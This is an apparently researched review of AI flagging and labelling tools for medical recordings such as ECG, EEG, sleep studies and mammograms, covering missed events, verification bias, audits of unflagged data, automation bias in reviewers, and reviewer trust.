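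Neither ratio applies directly to a single night. Technicians were 7.8 times as likely as the software to miss an arrhythmia in recordings of one or two days, and 17.9 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people tire and lose track as the data accumulate, while software does not. The trend is uncertain, though, because the confidence interval for the short recordings, 3.1 to 19.8, overlaps the one for the long recordings.

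Medicalgorithmics makes DeepRhythmAI and the recorder the patients wore. According to Johnson and colleagues, the company supplied the technology, data curation and statistical analyses, and paid Johnson consulting fees after she had designed the study. Current or former employees wrote the script that selected the strips, and the data remain on the company's systems. The steering group included no employees, and the company suggested no changes to the draft. The blinded panels protect the strip labels from the influence of these ties, but an independent team would still have to repeat the study, preferably with another recorder.

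### Arrhythmias that neither method found

The panels only saw arrhythmias that the AI or the technicians had reported, so a miss by one was counted only if the other had found the arrhythmia. Arrhythmias that both overlooked, known as joint misses, counted against neither.

If the AI and the technicians err independently, we can estimate how many arrhythmias both missed. Technicians found about 80% of the arrhythmias that the AI found, so they would also have found about 80% of those it missed. The 3.2 per 1,000 that technicians found among the AI's misses would be 80% of 4.0, leaving 0.8 per 1,000 that neither found. Their errors may not be independent, so the table also shows two larger numbers, chosen for illustration.

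| Missed by both, per 1,000 patients | All AI misses | All technician misses | Ratio | AI's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as published | 3.2 | 44.3 | 14 | 98.6% |
| 0.8, if errors are independent | 4.0 | 45.1 | 11 | 98.3% |
| 10 | 13.2 | 54.3 | 4 | 94% |
| 20 | 23.2 | 64.3 | 3 | 91% |

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that events missed by both methods would lower the sensitivity of each without changing which is better. That is correct, because these events add the same number of misses to both. But counting them could make the ratio of misses much smaller than 14, and a clinic that lets software clear recordings needs the total number of misses more than the ratio.

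### Which events both would miss

Software and people are most likely to miss the same event when the signal is weak. Both methods in the ECG study used the same two leads, so an arrhythmia that was clear only in another lead would have been hard for either to find. Adding a second reader of the same signal doesn't solve this. On the nocturnal videos described earlier, experts did poorly with subtle seizures even when the software had selected the right stretch.

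Unusual shapes are another likely cause. *Non-invasive measurements of ictal and interictal epileptiform activity using optically pumped magnetometers* describes a simple detector, not a neural network, that looked for brief, sharp events in recordings of the brain's magnetic field. The detector sometimes missed discharges made up of several spikes or of a spike followed by a slow wave, as well as some small spikes. A technician had already found these by eye, so they weren't joint misses, but small spikes are easy for a person to overlook too.

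A model can learn to miss the same events as the people who prepared its training data. ECG technicians curated the datasets used to train DeepRhythmAI, according to the paper's acknowledgements. If technicians tend to overlook a certain pattern, the training labels may omit it, and the model could learn to treat it as normal. The study did not measure whether this happened.

The risk of missed events is also higher for patients who differ from those in the training data, particularly if their recordings are unfamiliar to the local readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers installed Google's mammography system at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed so much from the earlier ones.

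Breast screening can reveal some cancers that both AI and human readers missed, because doctors may later diagnose them between screening rounds, as interval cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes research in which a commercial program, set to a strict threshold, found nearly one in four interval cancers that two human readers had missed. The program missed the other three in four or so. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at screening, so that figure is an upper limit on shared reading errors.

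The AI and human readers don't always miss the same cases, though. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* shows one cancer that all six readers missed and the AI found, and another that all six found and the AI missed. Both were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often either happens.

Missed findings also tend to be less serious, at least on chest X-rays. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, a program on a cautious setting cleared 60 abnormal images. The findings were clinically irrelevant in 45 of them, relevant in 11 and urgent in four. The program cleared none of the 19 critical cases, but 19 is too few to rule out a miss rate of about 15%.

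### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when the decision to check a case depends on the result of the test being evaluated. If experts check only what a tool flagged, they can find its false flags but not its misses, so the tool's recall looks better than it is.

The first invented night in an earlier section had 40 epochs with events, and the tool flagged 36 of them along with 64 others. An expert who reviewed only the 100 flagged epochs would find those 36 and miss the other four. Recall would appear to be 100%, but it is actually 90%. Precision would be correct at 36%, because it depends only on the flagged epochs.

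In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports and found possible discrepancies in 5,289. An external radiologist judged that 47 of these contained an important missed finding, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. Nobody rechecked the other 19,815 X-rays as part of the study, so radiologists missed important findings in at least 35 X-rays, and the number that the software also missed is unknown.

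The ECG study reduced the bias by checking what either method had flagged, but could not remove it. Following patients over time reduces it further. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on 115,973 mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54% and the first reader's was 44%, measured against all the cancers that had come to light by the end of that period. Both figures would have been higher if the study had counted only the cancers found at screening.

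Follow-up is harder to use for finding missed events in overnight recordings, because a patient's later seizure doesn't prove that the earlier recording contained one.

### Can software alone clear the rest?

The argument for leaving the unflagged part unread is that reading it would find few missed events and take a lot of technicians' time. In the ECG study, technicians found 3.2 critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients that the AI had missed, or about 47 among all 14,606 patients. Reading the remainder would have recovered those, but a technician would have had to work through two weeks of signal for every patient. Technicians could well find more disease by spending that time on patients who are still waiting for a recorder. Johnson and her co-authors write in their blog post that technicians are in short supply and patients wait a long time for results.

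Johnson and colleagues go further and consider AI-only analysis safe. They cite its negative predictive value of 99.9% and precision of 71%, which exceed the 99% and 70% that guidelines accept for ruling out heart problems with a single blood test. This comparison is weak. Sustained ventricular tachycardia affected about seven in 1,000 patients, so a program that cleared everyone would pass the 99% benchmark, with a negative predictive value of 99.3% for that arrhythmia. The AI's precision was also below 70% for three of the five arrhythmias.

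Evidence from breast screening is stronger in one respect, because radiologists read the images that the software had cleared. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 examinations in Germany. The AI tagged 262,055 as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among these, or 1.7 per 10,000.

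The control group is the most informative, since neither radiologist used the AI viewer or saw the tag. Those readers found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, which was 2% of all the cancers in that group. In the AI group, the rate was 1.3 per 10,000. The tag may have led some radiologists to look less carefully, but the numbers are small and radiologists chose when to use the viewer.

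Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. On these figures, reading the cleared part added little. However, the figures include only cancers detected at screening, and the company that makes the software employs some of the researchers.

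The Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) includes the abstract of a Spanish trial that tested this arrangement on 31,301 women. Radiologists double-read every examination without AI, while a parallel strategy counted examinations the AI rated low-risk as normal with no human reading. The AI strategy cut workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also recalled 14.8% more women, so its recall rate failed the trial's test of being no worse than standard reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers want further work on the legal and safety implications of leaving examinations unread.

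The largest randomised trial, described in ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, took place in Sweden and used a more cautious design. One radiologist read the low-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones, so a person still saw every mammogram. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, among almost 106,000 women. That supports using AI to reduce the number of human readers from two to one, which is a smaller step than removing them all.

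Even when human reading is worse on average, there are other reasons to be careful about leaving the remainder unread. A program repeats the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, while technicians' mistakes differ from one person to another. A software update could change what every site misses on the same day, and nobody would be reading the remainder to notice. Patients may also object more strongly to a miss when no person looked. A later section covers whether the law requires a person to look.

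For multi-day ECG, the evidence favours letting AI alone clear the unflagged part over the technician reading this would replace, provided that someone audits that part. There is much less evidence for EEG. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* reports that a network compared with seven experts found 82.5% of individual discharges at 99% specificity. The ambulatory EEG test described earlier used the original human reports as its reference standard, so it could not have shown that human reading was worse.

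### Auditing the unflagged part

A clinic can check what its tool leaves behind by having someone read a random sample of unflagged epochs. Suppose a share p of them contains a missed event. The chance that n randomly chosen epochs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

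The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. With 300 clean epochs, the miss rate is probably below 1%.

An eight-hour recording may leave some 850 epochs unflagged. If 1% of those contained missed events, that would be about eight epochs per night. On the invented night with 12 event epochs, the lenient threshold caught 11 and left 854 epochs unflagged. If up to eight of those could contain events, recall could be as low as 11 of 19, or 58%.

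The calculation assumes that the 300 epochs come from many nights. If they all came from the 850 unflagged epochs of one night, the clean sample would cover more than a third of them, and no more than six missed epochs could plausibly remain. But this would be weak evidence about other patients.

Showing that recall is at least 95% takes far more reading. If the tool catches 11 events per night, it can miss no more than about 0.6. To show this, an auditor would have to read around 4,400 epochs, or 37 hours of signal, and find no missed events. At 7.5 seconds per epoch, the manual staging pace used earlier, this would take about nine hours, or five to six minutes for each of 100 nights. The lenient tool, which misses one event epoch in 12, would fail this audit because the sample would contain about five missed events.

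When the sample does contain missed events, the clinic can use them to correct the recall estimate. If the auditor reads 10% of the unflagged epochs and finds four events, the best estimate is 40 missed events in total. The upper limit rises to about 4.7/n if the auditor finds one event and 6.3/n if the auditor finds two.

The auditor can find more misses in the same time by reading a larger share of the epochs that scored just below the threshold. The auditor then weights each group by the share read. The sample still has to include some of the lowest-scoring epochs, because a model can give an unusual event a very low score.

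If the clinical question is whether a recording contains any event, the sample should consist of whole recordings. Confirming the AI's rate of 3.2 missed arrhythmias per 1,000 patients would take about 940 clean recordings, or some 13,000 days of ECG, which hardly any clinic could review alone. An easier option is to run the tool silently while staff still read everything, as in the German control group, and compare the results.

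The auditor can miss events too. If they would notice only 80% of the missed events, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and even if they find no events in 300 epochs, there could still be about 11 missed events per night. People miss the most when they know that almost every epoch will be empty, as the auditor does. Mixing in epochs with known events would keep the auditor alert and measure their recall, but it would not test them on events that no expert has ever recognised. The audit therefore can't rule out events that both the AI and the auditor miss. Finding those takes different evidence, such as data from extra sensors worn on the same night.

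## Automation bias: what reviewers do when the tool is wrong

Reviewers who have seen a program's answer may read the same trace differently from those who haven't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2026) defines complacency, a closely related term, as a tendency not to scrutinise a tool's results properly.

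A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong output, such as a flag that marks a burst of muscle activity as a seizure. An error of omission is missing something because the tool didn't point to it, such as when a reviewer pages quickly past an unmarked seizure. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information, which would lead to omissions in particular.

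When reviewers see the full recording with the tool's marks, they can miss an event the tool didn't flag or accept a false flag. In flag-only review, they don't see the unflagged part, so an event missed there is the tool's error. Reviewers can also dismiss correct flags, as the earlier section on false flags describes.

### Flags and suggested labels

A flag marks part of a recording for review, while a suggested label is a proposed finding, such as "N2" for an epoch of sleep or "atrial fibrillation" for a strip of ECG. The two overlap, because a flag from a seizure detector also implies that the marked stretch contains a seizure.

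Sleep-staging software labels every epoch, so there are few opportunities for omission errors. Software that marks breathing events or leg movements can lead to errors of both omission and commission, because the technologist has to add missing marks and delete wrong ones.

Most of the experiments in this section tested labels, and their results may not apply to flags. In the comparison of three EEG programs described earlier, false flags seldom misled the specialists, but three specialists voted on each recording, which gave more protection than a single reviewer would have.

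### Wrong suggestions in sleep staging

Holm and colleagues tested how technologists respond to right and wrong suggestions. Sixteen sleep technologists staged one hour of sleep (120 epochs) from one person who wore a standard PSG and a self-applied home device at the same time. The home device has no chin sensor, and most of the technologists had never scored recordings from it. Each technologist staged the hour from both devices and did so again a week later, making four sessions in all.

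In one of the two sessions for each device, half of the epochs showed a suggested sleep stage. All the suggestions came from one human technologist's scoring, but half carried a scientist emoji and half a robot emoji, to test whether people treat advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. The team also replaced a fifth of the suggestions with wrong stages, copying mistakes that technologists commonly make.

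The reference standard was a majority vote of the participants in the standard PSG sessions without suggestions. The table shows how often technologists chose the reference stage.

| | Standard PSG | Self-applied device |
|---|---|---|
| Session without suggestions | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| Epoch with a correct suggestion | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Epoch with a wrong suggestion | 82.1% | 74.2% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about three points on standard PSG, so technologists overruled most of them. They lowered accuracy by seven points on the self-applied device. Holm and colleagues suggest that technologists who were less familiar with the signals deferred more to the tool.

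Over whole sessions on the self-applied device, accuracy was significantly lower with suggestions (78.3%) than without them (81.5%). On standard PSG, the difference was not statistically significant. The suggestions therefore reduced accuracy most on the device where technologists were most likely to want help.

The AI label made no significant difference to accuracy, but the confidence interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect. For a correct suggestion on standard PSG, the interval runs from about two points less accurate with the AI label to four points more accurate.

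Technologists spent an average of 2.2 seconds on an epoch when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 2.0 seconds per epoch in sessions without suggestions. The extra time suggests they often noticed a conflict between the suggestion and the trace. Holm and colleagues estimate that suggestions could cut a two-hour scoring job by 17 minutes, but they base this on the difference between correct and wrong suggestions. Sessions with suggestions were about 0.1 seconds per epoch slower than sessions without them, so the experiment doesn't support the claimed time saving.

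### Weak points in the experiment

Comparing correct and wrong suggestions probably exaggerates the suggestions' influence. Holm and colleagues planned for 20% of the suggestions to be wrong, but 32% were wrong for standard PSG and 42% for the self-applied device. The technologist who supplied the suggestions had originally matched the reference on only 76% of epochs. At least 12 of the 32 percentage points, and 22 of the 42, therefore came from ordinary disagreement between experts.

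Experts tend to disagree on epochs that are hard to stage, and technologists would have made more mistakes on those epochs even without a suggestion. Correct suggestions fell more often on easy epochs. A fairer test would compare the same technologist on the same epoch with and without the suggestion. The study design allows this comparison because everyone staged each recording twice.

The reference standard also favours unaided scoring, because the majority vote included each technologist's own unaided scores on standard PSG but not the scores they gave with suggestions. With 16 voters, the effect is probably small.

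Several of the paper's figures conflict. The baseline odds of a correct score are 8.25 in the text, or 89% accuracy, but 10.5 in the table for the same model, or 91%. For a wrong suggestion on the self-applied device, the odds ratios in the table imply an accuracy of 62% to 66%, compared with the 74.2% given elsewhere. If the table is right, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy much more than the headline result indicates. The paper also reports 9,158 scorings, although 64 sessions of 120 epochs make 7,680. The scoring platform can record changes to a score, which may explain the difference.

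The experiment covers one hour of recording from one sleeper, chosen for its clean signal. The statistical model has no term for the individual technologist, so it treats thousands of scorings by 16 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Holm and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and say the findings don't generalise to full nights or noisier recordings.

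### Whether higher agreement means better scoring

Several studies report that sleep technologists agree more with one another when they correct the same automatic scoring. This could be because the software helps them score correctly, or because they leave the same errors in place, an effect known as anchoring.

Younes, Raneri and Hanly (2016), in *Staging Sleep in Polysomnograms*, had two experienced technologists stage 56 PSGs by hand, and the two agreed on 78.9% of epochs. Months later, the technologists edited their own scoring after seeing where they differed, and agreement stayed about the same, at 78.1%. Both then edited the output of one automatic system epoch by epoch, and agreement rose to 86.5%. On a night of 960 epochs, that would reduce disagreements from about 203 to 130.

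Anchoring alone could produce a rise of that size. Suppose both technologists accept the software's label without checking on the same share of epochs, a, and score the rest as they would by hand:

agreement = a + (1 − a) × 0.789

If both technologists left the same 36% of epochs unchanged (a = 0.36), their agreement would reach 86.5%, as in the study, even if their scoring had not improved.

The failure of the earlier feedback also fits this explanation. The technologists came closer together when they were given the same starting point, but not when they were shown where they disagreed.

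But software may also help with tasks that people do poorly by eye. In *Minimizing Interrater Variability in Staging Sleep by Use of Computer-Derived Features*, a follow-up on staging disagreements, Younes and Hanly (2016) trace most of them to a few difficult judgements. These include whether slow delta waves add up to more than six seconds of an epoch, and whether the epoch contains a spindle or a K complex, brief EEG patterns that help to identify N2 sleep. A program can measure the duration of delta waves more consistently than a person can, and two technologists who both accept a correct measurement will agree on the right answer.

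In *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*, the 12 technicians also agreed more with one another when they corrected automatic scoring. The table gives median agreement (kappa) and scoring time.

| Task | Kappa by hand | Kappa when correcting software | Minutes by hand | Minutes when correcting software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
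| Sleep stages | 0.76 | 0.80 | 32.6 | 24.5 |
| Leg movements | 0.72 | 0.91 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Breathing events | 0.55 | 0.66 | 23.8 | 14.6 |
| Brief awakenings | 0.58 | 0.65 | 27.5 | 21.8 |

Leg movements had both the largest rise in agreement and the largest saving in time. The software may mark them so well that little needs correcting, or the technicians may have checked them less closely.

With the tool, the technicians agreed more closely on how often each patient's blood oxygen dropped, with a reliability coefficient of 0.98 compared with 0.84 by hand. But the median number of drops per hour rose from 6.5 to 12.0, and without an independent reference standard nobody can say which number was closer to the truth. The manual scoring always came first, so some of the change could be due to practice or to shifts in the technicians' habits over the months between.

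The most extreme results come from Somnolyzer, an automatic scoring system. *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* reports that an earlier study by Anderer and colleagues found a kappa of 0.68 between two experts working by hand and 0.991 when each expert checked the system's output. In a later study by the same group, the experts changed only 4% of epochs on average. If two experts each change 4% of the same starting scores, they can differ on at most 8% of epochs, however accurate those scores are. The system's quality checks also limited how many epochs the experts had to review, so the design guaranteed much of the agreement.

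The later study also compared manual scoring with the corrected automatic scoring, and the two matched on about 82% of epochs. Correcting the software's scoring therefore gave a different stage from manual scoring in almost one epoch in five, even though the experts changed only one in 25.

A wrong sleep stage is hard to define because experts often disagree. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* reports that 12 scorers were unanimous on only 32% of epochs in one dataset. Automatic scoring matched at least one expert on 98% to 99% of epochs. A technologist who accepts the software's label will therefore nearly always agree with at least one expert, which makes over-reliance difficult to detect from the scoring alone.

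Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving each of two technologists the output of a different program, with both programs similarly accurate. If the technologists still agree more than they do when working by hand, the software is probably improving their judgement. If agreement falls back to the manual level, most of the earlier rise came from the shared starting point.

### When a shared tool lowers agreement

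Giving readers the same tool doesn't always make them agree more. In *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, Io Lei, Gaya and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with grading how clean the bowel is in a capsule video. The grade matters because a reader can't rule out polyps where residue hides the bowel.

Experienced readers already agreed very well when they scored by hand. AI assistance did not improve agreement, and it made scores less consistent, particularly among less experienced readers. Average scores were also significantly lower with the AI.

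Io Lei and colleagues say the lower scores may mean that readers had difficulty interpreting the tool. If so, readers took the same output to mean different things, whereas a sleep stage such as "N2" leaves little to interpret. Lower scores could also lead a clinic to judge the bowel too dirty and ask the patient to repeat the test. This feasibility study doesn't show whether the manual or the AI-assisted scores were more accurate.

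### A computer score for seizure diagnosis

Reviewers can also rely on a tool too little. Kerr, McFarlane and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the impact of a computer-aided diagnostic score on the clinical diagnosis*, studied how people use a score that helps tell epileptic seizures from functional seizures, which look similar but have another cause. The score is a suggested diagnosis for a patient, based on an interview, so this study is less closely related to flagging parts of recordings than the sleep experiments are.

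The team wrote up 117 anonymised cases of patients with a diagnosis confirmed by video-EEG. Each reader saw the written history and chose a diagnosis, then saw the score with its estimated probability and could change the answer. The 163 readers included 17 epilepsy specialists and 19 general neurologists, but also 51 people who weren't clinicians. Together they gave 1,142 pairs of answers.

A statistical model sorted the readers into six groups by their performance. The score alone was right in about 76% of cases.

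| Group | Accuracy from the history | Accuracy after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 75% | 72% |
| Near highest | 67% | 82% |
| Intermediate, upper | 64% | 64% |
| Intermediate, lower | 59% | 55% |
| Average | 41% | 60% |
| Poor | 28% | 27% |

Only the near-highest and average groups improved significantly. The near-highest group sometimes switched to the score's answer, but only when that answer was right. Its accuracy, 82%, was higher than the score's own, but not significantly.

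The average group, 55% of readers, gained 21 points from switching to correct scores and lost four from switching to wrong ones. Its readers would still have done much better by copying the score every time.

A rough calculation suggests that the average group could not tell good advice from bad. If readers and the score made independent errors, only the score would have been right in 0.76 × 0.59, or about 45% of cases, and only the reader in 0.24 × 0.41, or about 10%. Readers gained 21 points out of the 45 and lost four out of the 10, so when they disagreed with the score, they followed it about 47% of the time when it was right and 41% when it was wrong. They gained because the score was right more often than they were. Readers and the score agreed slightly more often than chance would predict, so these percentages are approximate.

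The grouping is partly circular because the model formed the groups from the readers' answers both with and without the score, and the team then compared how much each group gained from the score. Some groups would appear to benefit even if the differences were mostly chance, especially as the median reader saw only four cases. The published gains for the two groups that improved also differ between the text (12 and 15 points) and the table (15 and 19).

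The highest group's result supports the team's expectation that experts would gain little. These readers may have trusted their own knowledge over an unfamiliar score. Kerr and colleagues developed the score themselves, so an independent group would need to repeat the test.

### Planted errors in radiology and ECG errors

Radiology experiments have found much larger effects than the one in sleep staging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard grade of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

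When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists (from 79.7% to 19.8%), 57 among moderately experienced ones (from 81.3% to 24.8%) and 37 among the most experienced (from 82.3% to 45.5%). In the sleep experiment, the gap between correct and wrong suggestions was nine points on standard PSG and 14 on the self-applied device, although a similar share of the suggestions was wrong.

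The technologists in the sleep experiment had no run of correct suggestions to build their confidence, and they could see from the start that many suggestions were doubtful. They also repeat the staging task hundreds of times a night. Either difference could explain the smaller effect, but no experiment described here has tested them side by side. According to the review, the mammography figures should not be generalised to practice because the system was simulated.

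*Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the error affected treatment, and patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. Although an ECG is a recording of a physiological signal, the computer's output in this example was again a label.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to flagging. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) in 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false mark from the software. Each radiologist read every scan once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart.

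This design would suit EEG well. Specialists could read the same recordings with and without flags, with some flags placed on artefacts that a panel had judged not to be epileptic. The share of these false flags that specialists accepted would measure commission errors. Comparing it with how often they marked the same artefacts as epileptic without flags would show how many of those errors the flags caused.

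### Events outside the marks

Omission errors are harder to study because the evidence is what the reviewer failed to notice. Holm and colleagues don't report how well technologists scored the half of a session without suggestions when the other half had them, but the published figures allow an estimate.

On the self-applied device, 58% of suggestions were correct, so accuracy on epochs with a suggestion should have averaged about 82% (0.58 × 88.0 + 0.42 × 74.2). Accuracy over the whole session averaged 78.3%, so epochs without a suggestion must have averaged about 74%, seven points lower than in sessions with no suggestions at all. If accuracy on epochs with a suggestion was as low as the odds ratios imply, the estimate for epochs without one rises to about 78%, still three points lower than in sessions with no suggestions.

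Technologists may have paid less attention to epochs without a suggestion, which would be an effect of omission. The unmarked epochs may also have been harder by chance, or inconsistencies in the published data may have distorted the estimate. Holm and colleagues could settle the question with their existing data.

The German breast-screening study described earlier provides more weak evidence, since radiologists who could use the AI viewer found fewer cancers in the examinations tagged as normal. A "normal" tag is more explicit than the absence of a flag, so it may discourage searching more strongly.

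A direct test would compare how often reviewers find the same unmarked events with and without marks elsewhere in the recording. To reliably detect a fall in the share found from 80% to 60%, researchers would need about 80 unmarked events read under each condition. A tool with 95% recall leaves five events in 100 unmarked, so collecting 80 real misses would take about 1,600 events. Hiding the tool's marks on events it did find would be much quicker. The hidden events would be easier on average than those the tool really misses, so the test would probably overestimate how many real misses a reviewer would find.

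### Loss of unaided skill

A reviewer who always works from a tool's output may become worse at reading without it. *From promise to practice*, a review of AI in clinical neurophysiology, warns that trainees may never develop the pattern recognition needed for complex cases, which it calls deskilling, or may learn waveforms wrongly by taking the AI's errors as correct, which it calls mis-skilling. The review does not measure either effect in EEG or sleep reading.

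Kerr and colleagues found no mis-skilling, but they defined it narrowly, as a reader changing their answer every time it differed from the score. No reader whose answers differed from the score more than twice did this. A median of four cases per reader is also too few to show whether anyone lost a skill that took years to acquire.

Flagging gives some reason for concern with long recordings because it removes so much of the practice of reading them. Someone who learned EEG from flagged segments alone would see very little normal background and have few chances to learn how drowsiness or chewing can resemble a discharge. An experienced reader would start with that knowledge but might lose some of it over the years.

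Automating sleep staging might affect skills differently. A physician who checks only the least certain quarter of the epochs would still practise the hardest judgements, and might improve at them. A trainee also needs the easy epochs to learn to recognise the unusual ones.

A loss of skill would also weaken the safeguards against the tool's errors. The audit of unflagged epochs described earlier needs a reviewer who can recognise a missed event without help. If technologists only lightly corrected the old program's labels and a hospital trained its next program on them, the new program could learn the same mistakes.

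A department could measure the change by having its reviewers read a set of recordings unaided before the tool arrives and a comparable set, also unaided, six or twelve months later. Reviewers at a hospital without the tool would read the same sets, to separate the tool's effect from ordinary change over time.

### Reading first and other fixes

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the tool's output, as every reader did in the study by Kerr and colleagues. The near-highest group never switched to a wrong score, but the average group did so in perhaps four in ten of the cases where it could. Committing to an answer may also make people defend it, since readers who were wrong moved to a correct score in only 30% to 45% of cases. No comparison group saw the history and score together, so the study can't show whether reading first helped or harmed.

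Reading a long recording before seeing the tool's flags takes up the time that the tool should save. A department could do this for only a sample of recordings. If 100 day-long EEGs take two hours each to read, reading five of them first would take ten hours instead of 200. The sample would also show how reviewers perform without the tool.

Younes and Hanly gave technologists measurements instead of a finished answer, using the same 56 PSGs as the earlier study. A technologist who sees that an epoch contains seven seconds of delta waves can check the figure against the trace and still has to choose the stage. Technologists can still anchor on a wrong measurement as readily as on a wrong label, but the error is confined to one feature.

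Software can also show which of its labels are doubtful. Holm and colleagues gave no confidence scores with their suggestions but propose adding information about uncertainty. *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight* marks doubtful labels with "gray areas", which are flags placed on top of the labels. Such warnings help only with errors in labels that the software marks as uncertain.

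A more accurate tool gives reviewers fewer errors to accept, but they may be less likely to catch each one. Suppose a program is wrong on 20% of a night's 960 epochs and the reviewer misses one in ten of those errors. About 19 errors reach the report. If a better program is wrong on only 2% of epochs, but the reviewer has come to trust it and misses six in ten errors, about 12 reach the report. The report has fewer errors, even though the reviewer catches only 40% of the program's mistakes instead of 90%. These figures are invented, but the very large effect in the mammography experiment followed a run of correct suggestions designed to build confidence.

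A clinic can measure how often its reviewers accept false flags by adding a few known ones to the worklist. If a reviewer rejects all of 60 planted flags, the true acceptance rate is probably below 5%, by the same rule of three used for auditing unflagged epochs. The software would have to remove the planted flags before anyone signs the report, and reviewers should know that the worklist contains some. Knowing this might make them more careful than usual, which would help patients but make the measured acceptance rate lower than their usual rate.

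## What makes reviewers trust or distrust the tool

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is the reviewer's belief that the tool does its job well, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a suggested label or leaving the unflagged part of a recording unread. A technologist who doubts a program may still accept its labels at the end of a long shift, and one who trusts it may check everything out of habit. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) defines appropriate reliance as relying on the AI when it is correct and ignoring it otherwise.

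More trust improves the result only if the tool is better than the reviewer. Suppose a technologist working alone stages 80% of epochs correctly. With a tool, they accept the suggested stage unchecked for some epochs and score the rest as usual.

| | Tool right on 90% of epochs | Tool right on 70% of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of labels unchecked | 82% | 78% |
| Accepts 60% of labels unchecked | 86% | 74% |
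| Follows the tool only when it is right | 98% | 94% |

Tripling the unchecked share raises accuracy by four points with the good tool and lowers it by four with the poor one. The last row assumes that the technologist and the tool make independent errors and that an epoch is wrong only if both are. Even the poor tool would then raise accuracy from 80% to 94%. Real reviewers fall well short of that because, like the largest group of readers in the seizure-diagnosis study, they often can't tell good advice from bad.

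AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* summarises an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged which remotely monitored patients would need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while inaccurate ones made it worse.

Relying too little on a tool also does harm, and more harm than relying on it too much, according to the title of a preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Which does more harm probably depends on how accurate the tool is, since ignoring an accurate one wastes more good advice.

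### A sleep-scoring platform with three technologists

*An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight* reports scoring time, agreement and what the technologists said about trust. The paper's platform serves Sleep Revolution, a European project that collects three-night sleep studies people record at home. The platform assigns sleep stages automatically and leaves the uncertain "gray areas" blank.

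Three technologists, two experienced and one less so, each scored the same ten recordings. For five of the recordings, they started from a standard commercial program's scoring and checked every epoch. For the other five, they started from the platform's scoring and checked only the gray areas. The researchers call the first condition "without AI", but it also began with automatic labels, so the study doesn't compare the platform with scoring by hand.

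Ten other technologists had already scored the recordings, and the researchers measured agreement with them using Fleiss's kappa. Kappa compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Suppose a night is 45% N2, 10% N1, and 15% each of wake, N3 and REM. Two people who assigned stages at random in those proportions would agree on 28% of epochs. If two real scorers agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or 0.72. Fleiss's kappa extends this to more than two scorers by averaging agreement over all pairs.

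| | Technologist 1 (experienced) | Technologist 2 (experienced) | Technologist 3 (less experienced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minutes, checking every epoch | 30 | 37 | 111 |
| Mean minutes, checking gray areas only | 21 | 26 | 46 |
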